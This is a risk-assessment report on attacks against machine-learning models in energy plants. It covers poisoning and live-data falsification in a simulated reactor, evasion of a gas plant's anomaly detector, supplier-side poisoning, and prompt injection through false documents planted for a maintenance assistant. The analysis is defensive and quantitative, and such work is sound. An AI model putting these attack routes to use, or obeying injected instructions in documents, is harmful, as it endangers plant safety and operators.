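The 2024 edition discusses AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but not as a target. By 2026, KraftCERT was also warning that AI systems can be vulnerable and can give attackers new ways into a network, but Havtil's summary gives no likelihood for this. Havtil's *KraftCERT's package of measures 2026* (2026) recommends general defences such as phishing-resistant logins, removal of unnecessary software, monitoring of exposed connections and regular drills, and none specifically for machine-learning models.

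The rating for destructive attacks limits how likely one kind of attack on a model can be. Wrecking a compressor by evading its anomaly detector is also a destructive attack on OT, so it can't be more likely than destructive attacks as a whole. The limit doesn't apply to copying a process model, because that is data theft, which KraftCERT ranks as the second-easiest goal. It also doesn't apply to causing false alarms until the operators stop the machine, because that is disruption.

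KraftCERT's ratings are harder to apply to poisoning of the example plant's maintenance model. If the attacker wants a neglected compressor to break, the goal fits KraftCERT's definition of destruction, which is rated "highly unlikely". But the main reasons for that rating don't apply, because the attacker needs no malware in the control system and may not have to defeat the shutdown system. An assessor who copies the rating into the row for the maintenance model is therefore relying on an argument about a different kind of attack. The poisoning would also go through a supplier, and in 2024 KraftCERT considered it highly likely that attacks on suppliers would affect the two sectors indirectly within one to three years. Most attacks on suppliers don't involve poisoning, so this doesn't make poisoning likely.

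### The simulated reactor

Spirito and Lamb's testbed consists of a reactor simulator, an industrial controller, an autonomous control system, a database of training data and a computer for the attacker. The simulator represents a conventional pressurised water reactor because no sufficiently detailed simulator was available for the advanced designs that interested them. The control system contains three kinds of model. The first detects malfunctions from 70 plant variables, the second classifies whether one steam generator is running steadily, and the third forecasts that generator's water level and flows. Spirito and Lamb left out a fourth model, which was meant to choose control actions.

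The study covers three models, each in two versions, one tuned by hand and one selected and tuned automatically by software. Each of these six models was attacked in three ways, through its training data, through its live data and directly, for a total of 18 attacks. Because the methods repeat and the models are related, these results are much weaker evidence than 18 independent attacks would be.

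The attacker is an insider, such as a contractor who can reach the control system's internal network while the reactor is shut down for maintenance. The attacker understands the control system thoroughly, connects their own computer by cable, and can pass off the work as routine retraining.

In the attack on training data, the insider obtained a database password and replaced the readings for water flowing into the steam generator with their highest recorded value. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the classifier worked almost as before, but the forecaster did not. The table shows the forecaster's average error on live data, where Spirito and Lamb report figures for both conditions.

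| Forecaster | Reactor power | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | Changing | 0.199 | 5.02 |
| Automatically tuned | Steady | 0.017 | 3.25 |
| Automatically tuned | Changing | 0.014 | 7.18 |

While power was changing, the hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow and the automatically tuned one too much, by 210 kg of water a second. A control system that acted on these forecasts could overfill the steam generator or let it run dry, and the malfunction detector would not raise an alarm. Spirito and Lamb inferred this from the forecasts because the model that would have chosen the control actions was missing. They expect relief valves and emergency water injection to prevent serious damage unless the attacker also defeats those systems, and they consider a shutdown followed by an investigation the most plausible result.

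The attack on live data falsified the position of a feedwater valve as it was sent from the controller to the control system. The false position looked like a malfunction and could make the control system shut down a healthy reactor. A fixed alarm limit on the valve's position would probably have reacted the same way, so by the earlier test the attack is ordinary data falsification and exploits the model very little.

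### What "high likelihood" means in the reactor study

Spirito and Lamb rate the likelihood of attacks on live data as high, on training data as medium and on the models as low, based on how complex an attack is and how much inside knowledge it requires. They rate live-data attacks highest because the tools are free and easy to find. They rate attacks on the models lowest because these take specialised knowledge and because the next retraining tends to overwrite the altered model. Retraining affects how long the damage lasts, which has little to do with how likely somebody is to attempt an attack.

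The assessment also assumes an attacker with expertise in cyber security, nuclear engineering and machine learning. The difference between an easy attack and a difficult one should be smaller for such a person, yet the ratings depend on that difference. They measure how easily someone could carry out each attack once they had access, but not whether anyone would get that access or want to use it.

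A high rating can go with a small probability. To use invented numbers, if a hostile insider gets this kind of access during one maintenance outage in 1,000, and the live-data attack works 90% of the time, the chance of a successful attack is at most 0.09% per outage. In practice it would be lower, because the insider gets access during an outage but the attack has to happen while the reactor is running, so the insider would have to leave a device behind or return later.

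Intent can reverse the ranking. Suppose poisoning the training data works only 50% of the time, but four in five hostile insiders prefer it because it looks like routine work. Out of 100 such insiders, 80 would try poisoning and 40 would succeed, while 18 of the other 20 would succeed by falsifying live data. Poisoning would then be more likely, although Spirito and Lamb rate it lower.

The frequency of hostile insiders is hard to establish. In its 2024 edition, KraftCERT found little basis for claims that the insider threat had grown, and noted that Norway had few known incidents or criminal cases. Spirito and Lamb mention reports of 500% and 380% increases in cyber attacks on the energy sector, but these percentages don't show how many attacks there were or how many involved insiders. They also cite malware infections at nuclear plants in Germany and India, neither of which directly compromised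 the core control systems.

The impact ratings have a different problem in that they don't all use the same scale. Spirito and Lamb define impact as the loss of accuracy after an attack. While power was changing, poisoning increased the automatically tuned forecaster's error about 520-fold and the hand-tuned forecaster's error 25-fold. Yet Spirito and Lamb put poisoning in the high-risk zone only for the hand-tuned version. They explain that the automatically tuned version triggered a safe shutdown before any damage could occur. Taking the shutdown into account is sensible, but it means that one version was rated by its loss of accuracy and the other by the effect on the plant.

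Earlier work at the same laboratory covered some of the missing steps. In *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ask whether an attacker could find the weaknesses, turn them into a plan, acquire the resources, get into the system and control its data. Their list of targets for a fictional reactor includes the supplier's experts and quarterly software updates as well as the plant's own databases. An assessor could work through these questions before applying the 2023 ratings, to cover access through a supplier. The assessor would still need another source for the attacker's goal, since the 2021 example assumes someone who wants to interrupt energy production.

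### Faults, barriers and attacks offshore

Markussen and colleagues start with an accident and work back to its possible causes. These include a model that has too little training data, fits that data too closely, or becomes less accurate as conditions change, as well as software failures, hardware failures and attacks. They don't rate how likely attacks are, because Norwegian offshore regulation assumes that things will go wrong and requires barriers that work whatever the cause.

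Engineers do estimate how often faults occur, but under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, they can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To claim a lower rate, they have to build the system to the standard's stricter requirements. A few trouble-free years with an AI-based controller aren't enough. If the only barrier is an operator who has to notice the problem and act, the recommendation is to assume that the operator reduces the rate at most tenfold, to about once in 114 years.

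Neither number can serve as the likelihood of an attack. The 11-year figure is a limit on what an engineer may claim about faults, and it doesn't depend on how many enemies a plant has. Fault rates also depend on the conditions a system happens to meet, whereas an attacker chooses them. If a detector misses one fault in 1,000 during testing, an attacker who discovers which one can cause it every time, making the miss rate for the attack 100%. Testing is harder still if a model gives different results for the same input, which Markussen and colleagues expect with some AI systems.

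The tenfold credit for an operator is equally fragile. Markussen and colleagues warn that bad data can mislead the software and the operator together, and that even an expert may miss a small deviation from normal operation. They also cite research showing that people become worse at monitoring a system as it grows more capable and complex. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses. If the operator's screen shows the same false readings that deceived the model, the operator may not reduce the risk at all.

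A random-fault rate can still be useful for a barrier that the attack doesn't affect. Suppose there is a 1% chance per year that somebody overloads one of the example plant's compressors by evading the detector, and the shutdown system fails to act once in 100 demands. The chance of a wrecked compressor is then about 0.01% a year if the attacker hasn't tampered with the shutdown system, but 1% if the attacker has disabled it first. The assessor has to estimate separately how often an attacker could disable the shutdown system, because records of random faults don't measure that.

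Markussen and colleagues limit their study to the safety of people and the environment, as Havtil's regulations largely do. They note that the regulations set no strict requirements for systems that matter only to production, so companies can introduce AI there more easily. An attack that makes a detector raise false alarms until the operators stop the gas would hurt nobody and mostly fall outside their study. KraftCERT would count such an attack as disruption, which it rates as likely mainly because of ransomware. The unnecessary reactor shutdown in Spirito and Lamb's study is the closest match to this attack, but its high rating applies only to an insider who is already connected to the network.

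## How is an assessment of one plant worked out and used?

None of these sector assessments gives the owner of a single plant a probability for their own site. The example gas plant shows how to produce one, starting with the anomaly detector on its compressors. Every input is illustrative, and a real owner would replace each one with a range based on the plant's logs, its suppliers' records and the judgement of people who know the likely attackers.

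### The event and the formula

The assessment estimates the likelihood that, within the next year, an intruder alters readings to mislead the anomaly detector and a compressor then needs unplanned repair or stands idle for more than a day. It excludes ransomware on the detector's computer, a replay that would have fooled a fixed alarm just as well, and an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. Those events may be more likely, but they need separate estimates.

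The probability of the event is

P = 1 − exp(−λ·a·m·s)

where λ is the number of serious intrusion attempts a year, meaning attempts by somebody who is working to get into this plant and not just scanning its internet addresses. The chance that an attempt reaches the readings on their way to the detector is a. The chance that an intruder who has got that far chooses to attack the model is m. The chance that such an attack causes the defined harm, despite the operators, the shutdown system and any other barriers, is s.

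Harmful attacks occur at a rate of λ·a·m·s a year, and the chance of a year without one is exp(−λ·a·m·s), as in the earlier calculation for an empty record. When attacks are rare, P, the chance of at least one in a year, almost equals the rate. A rate of 0.00025 gives a probability of 0.00024997, but a rate of 0.5 gives a probability of only 0.39.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published precedent. It models nine kinds of cyber attack in which the attacker uses AI, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The same calculation can be used for attacks that target a plant's machine-learning systems. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the same caution applies to the figures below.

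### Combining the ranges

Each input has a 90% range, meaning the assessor sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The calculation treats the inputs as independent and lognormal. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits an assessor who is unsure by a factor of three or ten rather than by a fixed amount. The median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. For λ, this is √(0.5 × 5), or about 1.6.

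The half-width h of a range is half the number of powers of ten between its ends. The range for λ covers a factor of ten, so its half-width is 0.5.

| Input | 90% range | Median | h | h² | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, attempts a year | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 24% |
| a, access | 0.01–0.1 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 24% |
| m, choice of the model | 0.005–0.1 | 0.022 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 40% |
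| s, harm despite barriers | 0.1–0.5 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 12% |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.00025 a year, or 1 in 4,000. The half-widths do not simply add up. For independent inputs, their squares do:

H = √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.42 + 0.12) ≈ 1.02

Ten to the power 1.02 is about 10.5, so the 90% range runs from 0.00025 / 10.5 to 0.00025 × 10.5. This is about 0.00002 to 0.003, or roughly 1 in 42,000 to 1 in 380, for the year.

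A common shortcut is to multiply the four low ends together and then the four high ends. This gives a range from 0.0000025 to 0.025, a factor of 10,000, whereas the proper range covers a factor of about 110. The shortcut's range is too wide because its ends require the assessor to be wrong in the same direction on all four inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four lie above their ranges is 0.05^4, or about 1 in 160,000. The result is closer to a 99.9% range than a 90% one.

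The mean is about 0.0007, nearly three times the median, because the distribution has a long tail of high values. An owner who wants to know the expected cost should use the mean. Unlike medians, means can also be added across different attacks.

Monte Carlo simulation can do the same job. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Simulation becomes necessary when the inputs have distributions of other shapes or hard limits. For example, about one draw in 900 from a lognormal s would exceed 1, and a simulation can cap s at 1.

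### Which input matters most

The intruder's choice, m, contributes 40% of the uncertainty. If the owner learned its exact value, and that value equalled the median, the range for P would narrow from a factor of 110 to a factor of about 38. Learning s exactly would only narrow it to a factor of about 84. Better information about what intruders do once inside would therefore improve this estimate more than better testing of the detector.

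m is also the hardest input to research. Incident-response firms could help, since they see what intruders search for and copy. Logs that record who opened the detector's settings would help too, although an intruder who copies everything on a server reveals little about what they wanted.

The ranking depends on the ranges chosen and does not carry over to other plants. In the nine models by Murray and colleagues, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty. For an owner with good records of intrusions but an untested shutdown system, s might be the largest source of uncertainty.

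### When the choice and the harm are related

The calculation treats m and s as independent, which is doubtful. If intruders are more skilled than the assessor thinks, more of them will consider attacking the model and more of those attacks will work. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of m and s, the median stays at 0.00025, but the top of the range rises from 0.0026 to 0.0034 and the mean from 0.0007 to 0.0009.

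The correlation could also be negative. A weak shutdown system makes harm more likely once an attack has started, but it also makes crude sabotage easier, so fewer intruders have a reason to attack the detector. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the top of the range to 0.002. For models with several related inputs, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the suitable methods. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence between them.

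These are modest changes. A much larger error arises if the assessor averages m and s separately over all intruders, as with the leaked copy of the detector earlier. Imagine that 95 of every 100 intruders are ordinary criminals, of whom 0.5% would attack the model and 10% of those would succeed. The other five are specialists, of whom 40% would attack it and 60% of those would succeed. Averaged over all 100, m is about 2.5% and s is 12.5%, which multiply to 0.3%. The correct figure is

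0.95 × 0.005 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0125

or about 1.2%, four times as high. The intruders who attack the model are mostly specialists, and among those who attack it the success rate is about 50%. Correlating two uncertain averages does not repair this. The assessor has to ask for the chance of harm among intruders who would choose this attack, which is how the formula defines s.

### The plant's other two models

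The same formula works for poisoning the maintenance model and for prompt injection of the language-model assistant, but each input describes something different.

| | Evasion of the detector | Poisoning through the supplier's cloud | Prompt injection of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Serious attempts on the plant: 0.5–5 | Serious attempts on the supplier, including by staff: 1–10 | Attempts to get a false document to the plant: 5–50 |
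| a | Reaches the readings: 0.01–0.1 | Can alter the training data: 0.02–0.2 | Document enters the library: 0.05–0.5 |
| m | Attacks the detector: 0.005–0.1 | Poisons the data instead of encrypting or stealing it: 0.001–0.02 | Document contains instructions for the assistant: 0.002–0.05 |
| s | Harm despite barriers: 0.1–0.5 | Missed servicing damages a compressor: 0.05–0.3 | Somebody follows the answer and damage results: 0.002–0.02 |
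| Median P | 0.00025 | 0.00011 | 0.00016 |
| 90% range | 0.00002–0.003 | 0.00001–0.001 | 0.00001–0.002 |

The three ranges overlap so much that the order of the medians means little, and the steps leading to each result are more informative. In the median case, documents containing instructions meant for the assistant enter the library at a rate of 0.025 a year, more than 20 times the rate of attacks on the detector. Few of those documents lead to compressor damage, because somebody has to ask the right question, believe the answer and skip work that turns out to be needed. The probability would be much higher if the event were defined as "the assistant gives a manipulated answer", which might be the right definition for an owner who plans to let the assistant issue work orders.

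An estimate for poisoning has to cover attacks that begin this year, even if the damage appears long afterwards. λ describes the supplier, so a company with ten such plants can't treat them as ten independent chances of poisoning.

Adding the three means gives about 0.0015 a year for harm from any of these attacks. The total leaves out attacks that the assessment team has not thought of.

### Questioning the experts

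No database contains m for gas plants, so somebody has to judge it. Asking one respected engineer for a number is a poor way to do this. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested a better procedure on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known within months, such as the density of a harmful starfish. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first answer alone, then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss their reasons and answer again in private. The organiser combines the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

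For each question, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they choose this level themselves. The organiser then stretches or shrinks the limits to a common confidence level. If an expert puts m between 0.01 and 0.05 with a best guess of 0.02 and 60% confidence, the organiser gets a 90% range by moving each limit to 1.5 times its distance from the best guess, which gives 0.005 to 0.065. This method can push a lower limit below zero. Stretching the limits on a logarithmic scale avoids that and suits small probabilities better.

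After the discussion, the 80% ranges of the median group contained the true answer 77% of the time, up from 69% before. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come just from thinking again. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 participants combined, and Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 to allow for dropouts.

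For the gas plant, such a group could include a control engineer, an operator, a machine-learning specialist, an investigator of industrial intrusions and someone from the supplier. Each question has to state its condition. For *m*, the organiser might ask, "Of 1,000 intruders who have reached the network that carries this detector's readings, how many would try to deceive the detector?" An expert asked only "How likely is an attack on the detector?" may include the difficulty of reaching the network, which *a* already covers.

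The way the organiser combines the experts' answers also affects the result. If one expert puts m between 0.001 and 0.01 and another between 0.05 and 0.5, averaging the limits gives 0.026 to 0.26, which excludes the first expert's entire range. Murray and colleagues instead pick an expert at random for each run of the simulation and take every input from that person. This keeps both opinions and preserves correlations between each expert's answers, since someone who expects skilled attackers will tend to give high values throughout. The method works only if every expert answers every question, including those outside their field.

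Their study also shows how much effort this takes. Of the 43 cyber security experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and each had to supply 50 estimates for a single model. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline the experts were supposed to start from. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. In the gas plant's formula, λ is the only input with no upper limit, so it deserves the most discussion. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who review a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its numbers, so the organiser should collect first estimates before showing anybody a draft.

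An owner could use language models to find arguments that the experts have missed, but not to replace the experts until somebody has tested the models on questions with known answers. In the same study, estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average for probabilities, but were up to 70% lower for quantities, and they expressed less uncertainty. Newer models may do better.

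### Calibrating the experts

An expert is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. Few people manage this without practice. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were consistently overconfident, but that two minutes of training significantly reduced this. Such brief training is worth including in any workshop.

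The organiser cannot check an estimate of m against events, but can test how well the expert who made it estimates other quantities. The usual method is Cooke's Classical Model, which gives experts "seed questions" whose answers the organiser knows and they do not. For each question, experts give three values, which they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer fall below the lowest value and about one above the highest. If five fall below and six above, the expert's ranges are far too narrow. The method combines calibration with informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, into a single score and gives higher-scoring experts more weight.

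*Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used this method to weight cyber security experts, asking them, for example, how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year. For the gas plant, the organiser could ask how many of last year's false alarms came from faulty sensors, or how long the supplier took to install its last ten security updates. The method probably needs more than ten such questions, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and each takes up the experts' time.

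Critics of the method have long pointed out that the choice of questions affects the weights. Related questions are a particular problem. If six of the 12 concern ransomware in the same unusual year, an expert who misjudged that year gets all six wrong because of one mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a statistical correction, but an organiser can avoid much of the problem by drawing the questions from different years and subjects.

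Poor calibration can change the assessment considerably. If the range for m came from someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, its half-width should be about 2.4 times as large. The range then runs from about 0.0006 to 0.86, so the group knows almost nothing about m.

### Counting each fact once

An assessor can easily count the same evidence several times. For example, AI agents have completed attacks on simulated networks, and an assessor may conclude that such agents double the chance of access. If the assessor also doubles λ because "attackers are more capable", then doubles the final result because experts are worried about AI, a single finding has multiplied the estimate by eight.

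Lukošiūtė and Swanda distinguish what a tool can do from whether attackers adopt it. In the formula, evidence about what a tool can do belongs in a or s, while evidence that more people are attempting intrusions belongs in λ. A benchmark result alone is a reason to change a, but λ should change only if attempts have increased or there is a separate reason to expect an increase.

They also noted in January 2025 that nobody had documented a malicious attacker using adversarial examples computed from gradients to harm a working system. This supports a low m, because it suggests that attackers choose other methods. It would be a mistake to lower s for the same reason, since a lack of attempts isn't evidence that attempts would fail.

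The absence of recorded industrial attacks can help set m or update the combined rate λ·a·m, but not both. With the earlier invented figures, 500 plant-years without an attack gave a mean rate of 0.1% a year. If an assessor chose a low m because of that record and then used the same record to update the result, the second use would cut the rate to 0.05%, although nobody had observed anything new.

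Attack-potential scores raise the same issue. The assessor can use the effort an attack takes to estimate a and s, but should not add it as a fifth factor. Difficulty may also justify a lower m, because intruders avoid attacks they expect to fail. Difficulty affects each input for a different reason, which the assessor should be able to state. A simple way to enforce this is a table with one row for each piece of evidence and one column for each input. Any row with marks in two columns needs a written explanation.

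### From a probability to a budget

If the defined harm would cost $5 million in repairs and lost production, the mean probability of 0.0007 gives an expected loss of about $3,500 a year. The 90% range for the probability gives an expected loss of between about $120 and $13,000 a year. The owner can compare these figures with the price of a defence.

One option is to harden the detector, which means designing or training it so that altered inputs fool it less often. If this costs $20,000 a year and halves s, it saves about $1,750 a year on average, and only about $6,600 even at the top of the range. Although the estimate is very uncertain, it is enough for the owner to reject this option without settling what m is.

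Access control that halves *a* saves the same $1,750 on this event, but most of its value comes from reducing ordinary sabotage. With these inputs, intruders reach the detector's readings about 0.08 times a year on average. If they stop a compressor in a fifth of these intrusions, at the same cost of $5 million, the expected loss from ordinary sabotage is $80,000 a year, and the better access control saves $40,000 of it. Counting only attacks on AI would leave out more than 95% of the measure's benefit.

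The result for hardening changes if the supplier pays. A supplier that sells the same detector to 200 plants could spend the same $20,000 and save its customers a total of about $350,000 a year, assuming the plants are alike and one hardened model works for all of them.

### When a hardened model pays for itself

Hardening often makes a model less accurate on ordinary data. Raff and colleagues work out how much accuracy an owner should be willing to give up. A normal model has accuracy A, and the hardened or "robust" one has accuracy A − z. A share p of all predictions is made on adversarial inputs. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others.

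If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when their error rates match:

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

The left side is the normal model's ordinary errors plus its errors under attack. Multiplying it out gives 1 − A + Ap, so the condition becomes

Ap = z

For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, z is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The robust model is therefore worth having only if its accuracy is above 0.95 − 0.0095, or 94.05%, before counting the cost of building it. That cost can be high, since Raff and colleagues report that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. However, a compressor detector is small, so even a thousandfold increase may be affordable.

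The p in this condition is a share of predictions, not a yearly probability. In the median case, somebody attacks the detector at a rate of about 0.0011 a year. If such an attack lasts a week and the detector makes predictions at a constant rate, the expected share of adversarial predictions is

0.0011 × 7/365 ≈ 0.00002

and the owner should give up no more than 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. Putting the yearly figure in place of p would make the permitted loss about 50 times too large.

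Errors rarely cost the same, though. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With the same p and k = 1,000, the owner could accept a loss of about 2 percentage points in accuracy. The decision therefore depends heavily on k. This is hard to define for a detector that makes a prediction every second, because a week of wrong predictions may result in only one broken compressor. Accuracy is also a crude measure for a detector, because faults are so rare that a model that never raised an alarm would score close to 100%. For the gas plant, a comparison of yearly losses is easier to interpret. The break-even condition suits models that face a steady stream of attacks, such as spam filters.

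### Comparing the defences

Raff and colleagues recommend first considering measures outside the model. Several of these suit the gas plant. Independent barriers should be considered alongside them, although the paper does not cover them.

| Measure | Input it lowers | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening the model | s for evasion | Poisoned data, or an intruder who stops the controller |
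| Access control | a for all three attacks | Insiders and stolen accounts with valid permissions |
| Data signing | a for poisoning | Readings that were false before anyone signed them |
| Independent barriers | s for all three attacks | Harm that the barrier does not measure |

Data signing attaches a code to each record, and the code no longer matches if anyone changes the record. The plant could sign its readings before sending them to the supplier's cloud, and the supplier could check the signatures before each monthly retraining. The supplier would then detect an intruder's changes to stored data and could restore an earlier, valid copy. Signing does not help against an engineer who holds the key or who changes the data after the check. Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for the average organisation, but they mostly have outsiders in mind, and an insider at the supplier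 who handles the data every month has much better access.

They also suggest auditing a random sample of predictions to put an upper bound on p. If 300 predictions contain no attack, the rule of three gives a bound of 1%. This works when attacks are a regular part of the traffic. At a plant, an attack might occupy one week in many years, so a clean audit one month is almost no evidence that the next month will be free of attacks.

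A barrier can be a procedure as well as a shutdown system. For the maintenance model, it could be a rule to service every compressor after a fixed number of hours, whatever the model predicts. For the assistant, it could be a list of compulsory inspections that technicians receive from a separate system. Neither requires knowledge of machine learning, and both also protect against model errors that no attack caused. The fixed service interval loses some of the savings the owner bought the model to achieve, and the comparison should include that cost.

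If the owner considers hardening, tests can show which detector to choose. In *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023) estimate the probability of damage as the chance that an attack fools the model multiplied by the chance that nobody notices the altered input. Suppose attacks fool one detector 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, but engineers notice 80% of the altered inputs that fool the first and only 50% of those that fool the second. The probabilities of unnoticed success are then 16% and 30%, so the first detector may be safer. Klemenc and Trittenbach warn that testing with random changes underestimates a real attacker, who searches for changes that work. The test should therefore use attacks that the expected intruder could run.

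Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for some owners, including government bodies and their suppliers, organisations that offer attackers a high reward, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. The gas plant's supplier is in the last group. They also expect the balance to shift towards robust models, because attacking the model may become the easiest option left as ordinary security improves.

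### When to estimate again

An estimate should come with a date and a list of observations that would make it invalid. For the gas plant, the list might look like this:

| Observation | Inputs to reconsider |
|---|---|
| An intruder is found on the control network | λ, a and m, immediately |
| Somebody copies the detector's settings, training data or weights | m and s |
| A credible report describes an attack on any industrial model | m |
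| An international crisis begins, or authorities warn the sector | λ and m |
| AI agents complete attacks on defended industrial networks in tests | a |
| The plant adds a remote connection or changes supplier | a |
| The detector gains the power to slow or stop a compressor | s, and the definition of the event |
| A barrier is bypassed, fails a test or loses its independence | s |
| Operators miss falsified readings in a drill | s |
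| The assistant gains the ability to create work orders | s for prompt injection |

Some of these matter far more than others. Once an intruder has reached the detector's readings, λ and a no longer enter the calculation, and the median chance of harm from that one intrusion is m × s, or about 0.5%, which is 20 times the original figure for the whole year. A warning from the authorities might double or triple λ, which would not change the decision about hardening. The owner can calculate in advance how large an increase would justify reconsidering it. A measure that costs $20,000 a year and halves the chance of a $5 million loss breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.8%, more than ten times the current mean.

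The estimate also needs an expiry date, even if nothing on the list happens. Murray and colleagues note that cyber security data more than a year old may no longer describe current conditions. Attackers' intrusion tools have recently improved within months, so the owner might review input a every six months and the other inputs every year.

At each review, the assessor should compare the old ranges with what has happened since. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, points out that a forecast of a tenfold increase is easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" one. One plant will probably never have enough attacks on its detector to test P itself, but the assessor can test λ within a year or two. If the range was 0.5 to 5 and the plant then logs 12 serious attempts in a year, either the range was too low or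 the plant's circumstances have changed. The assessor has to find out which before reusing the other three inputs.
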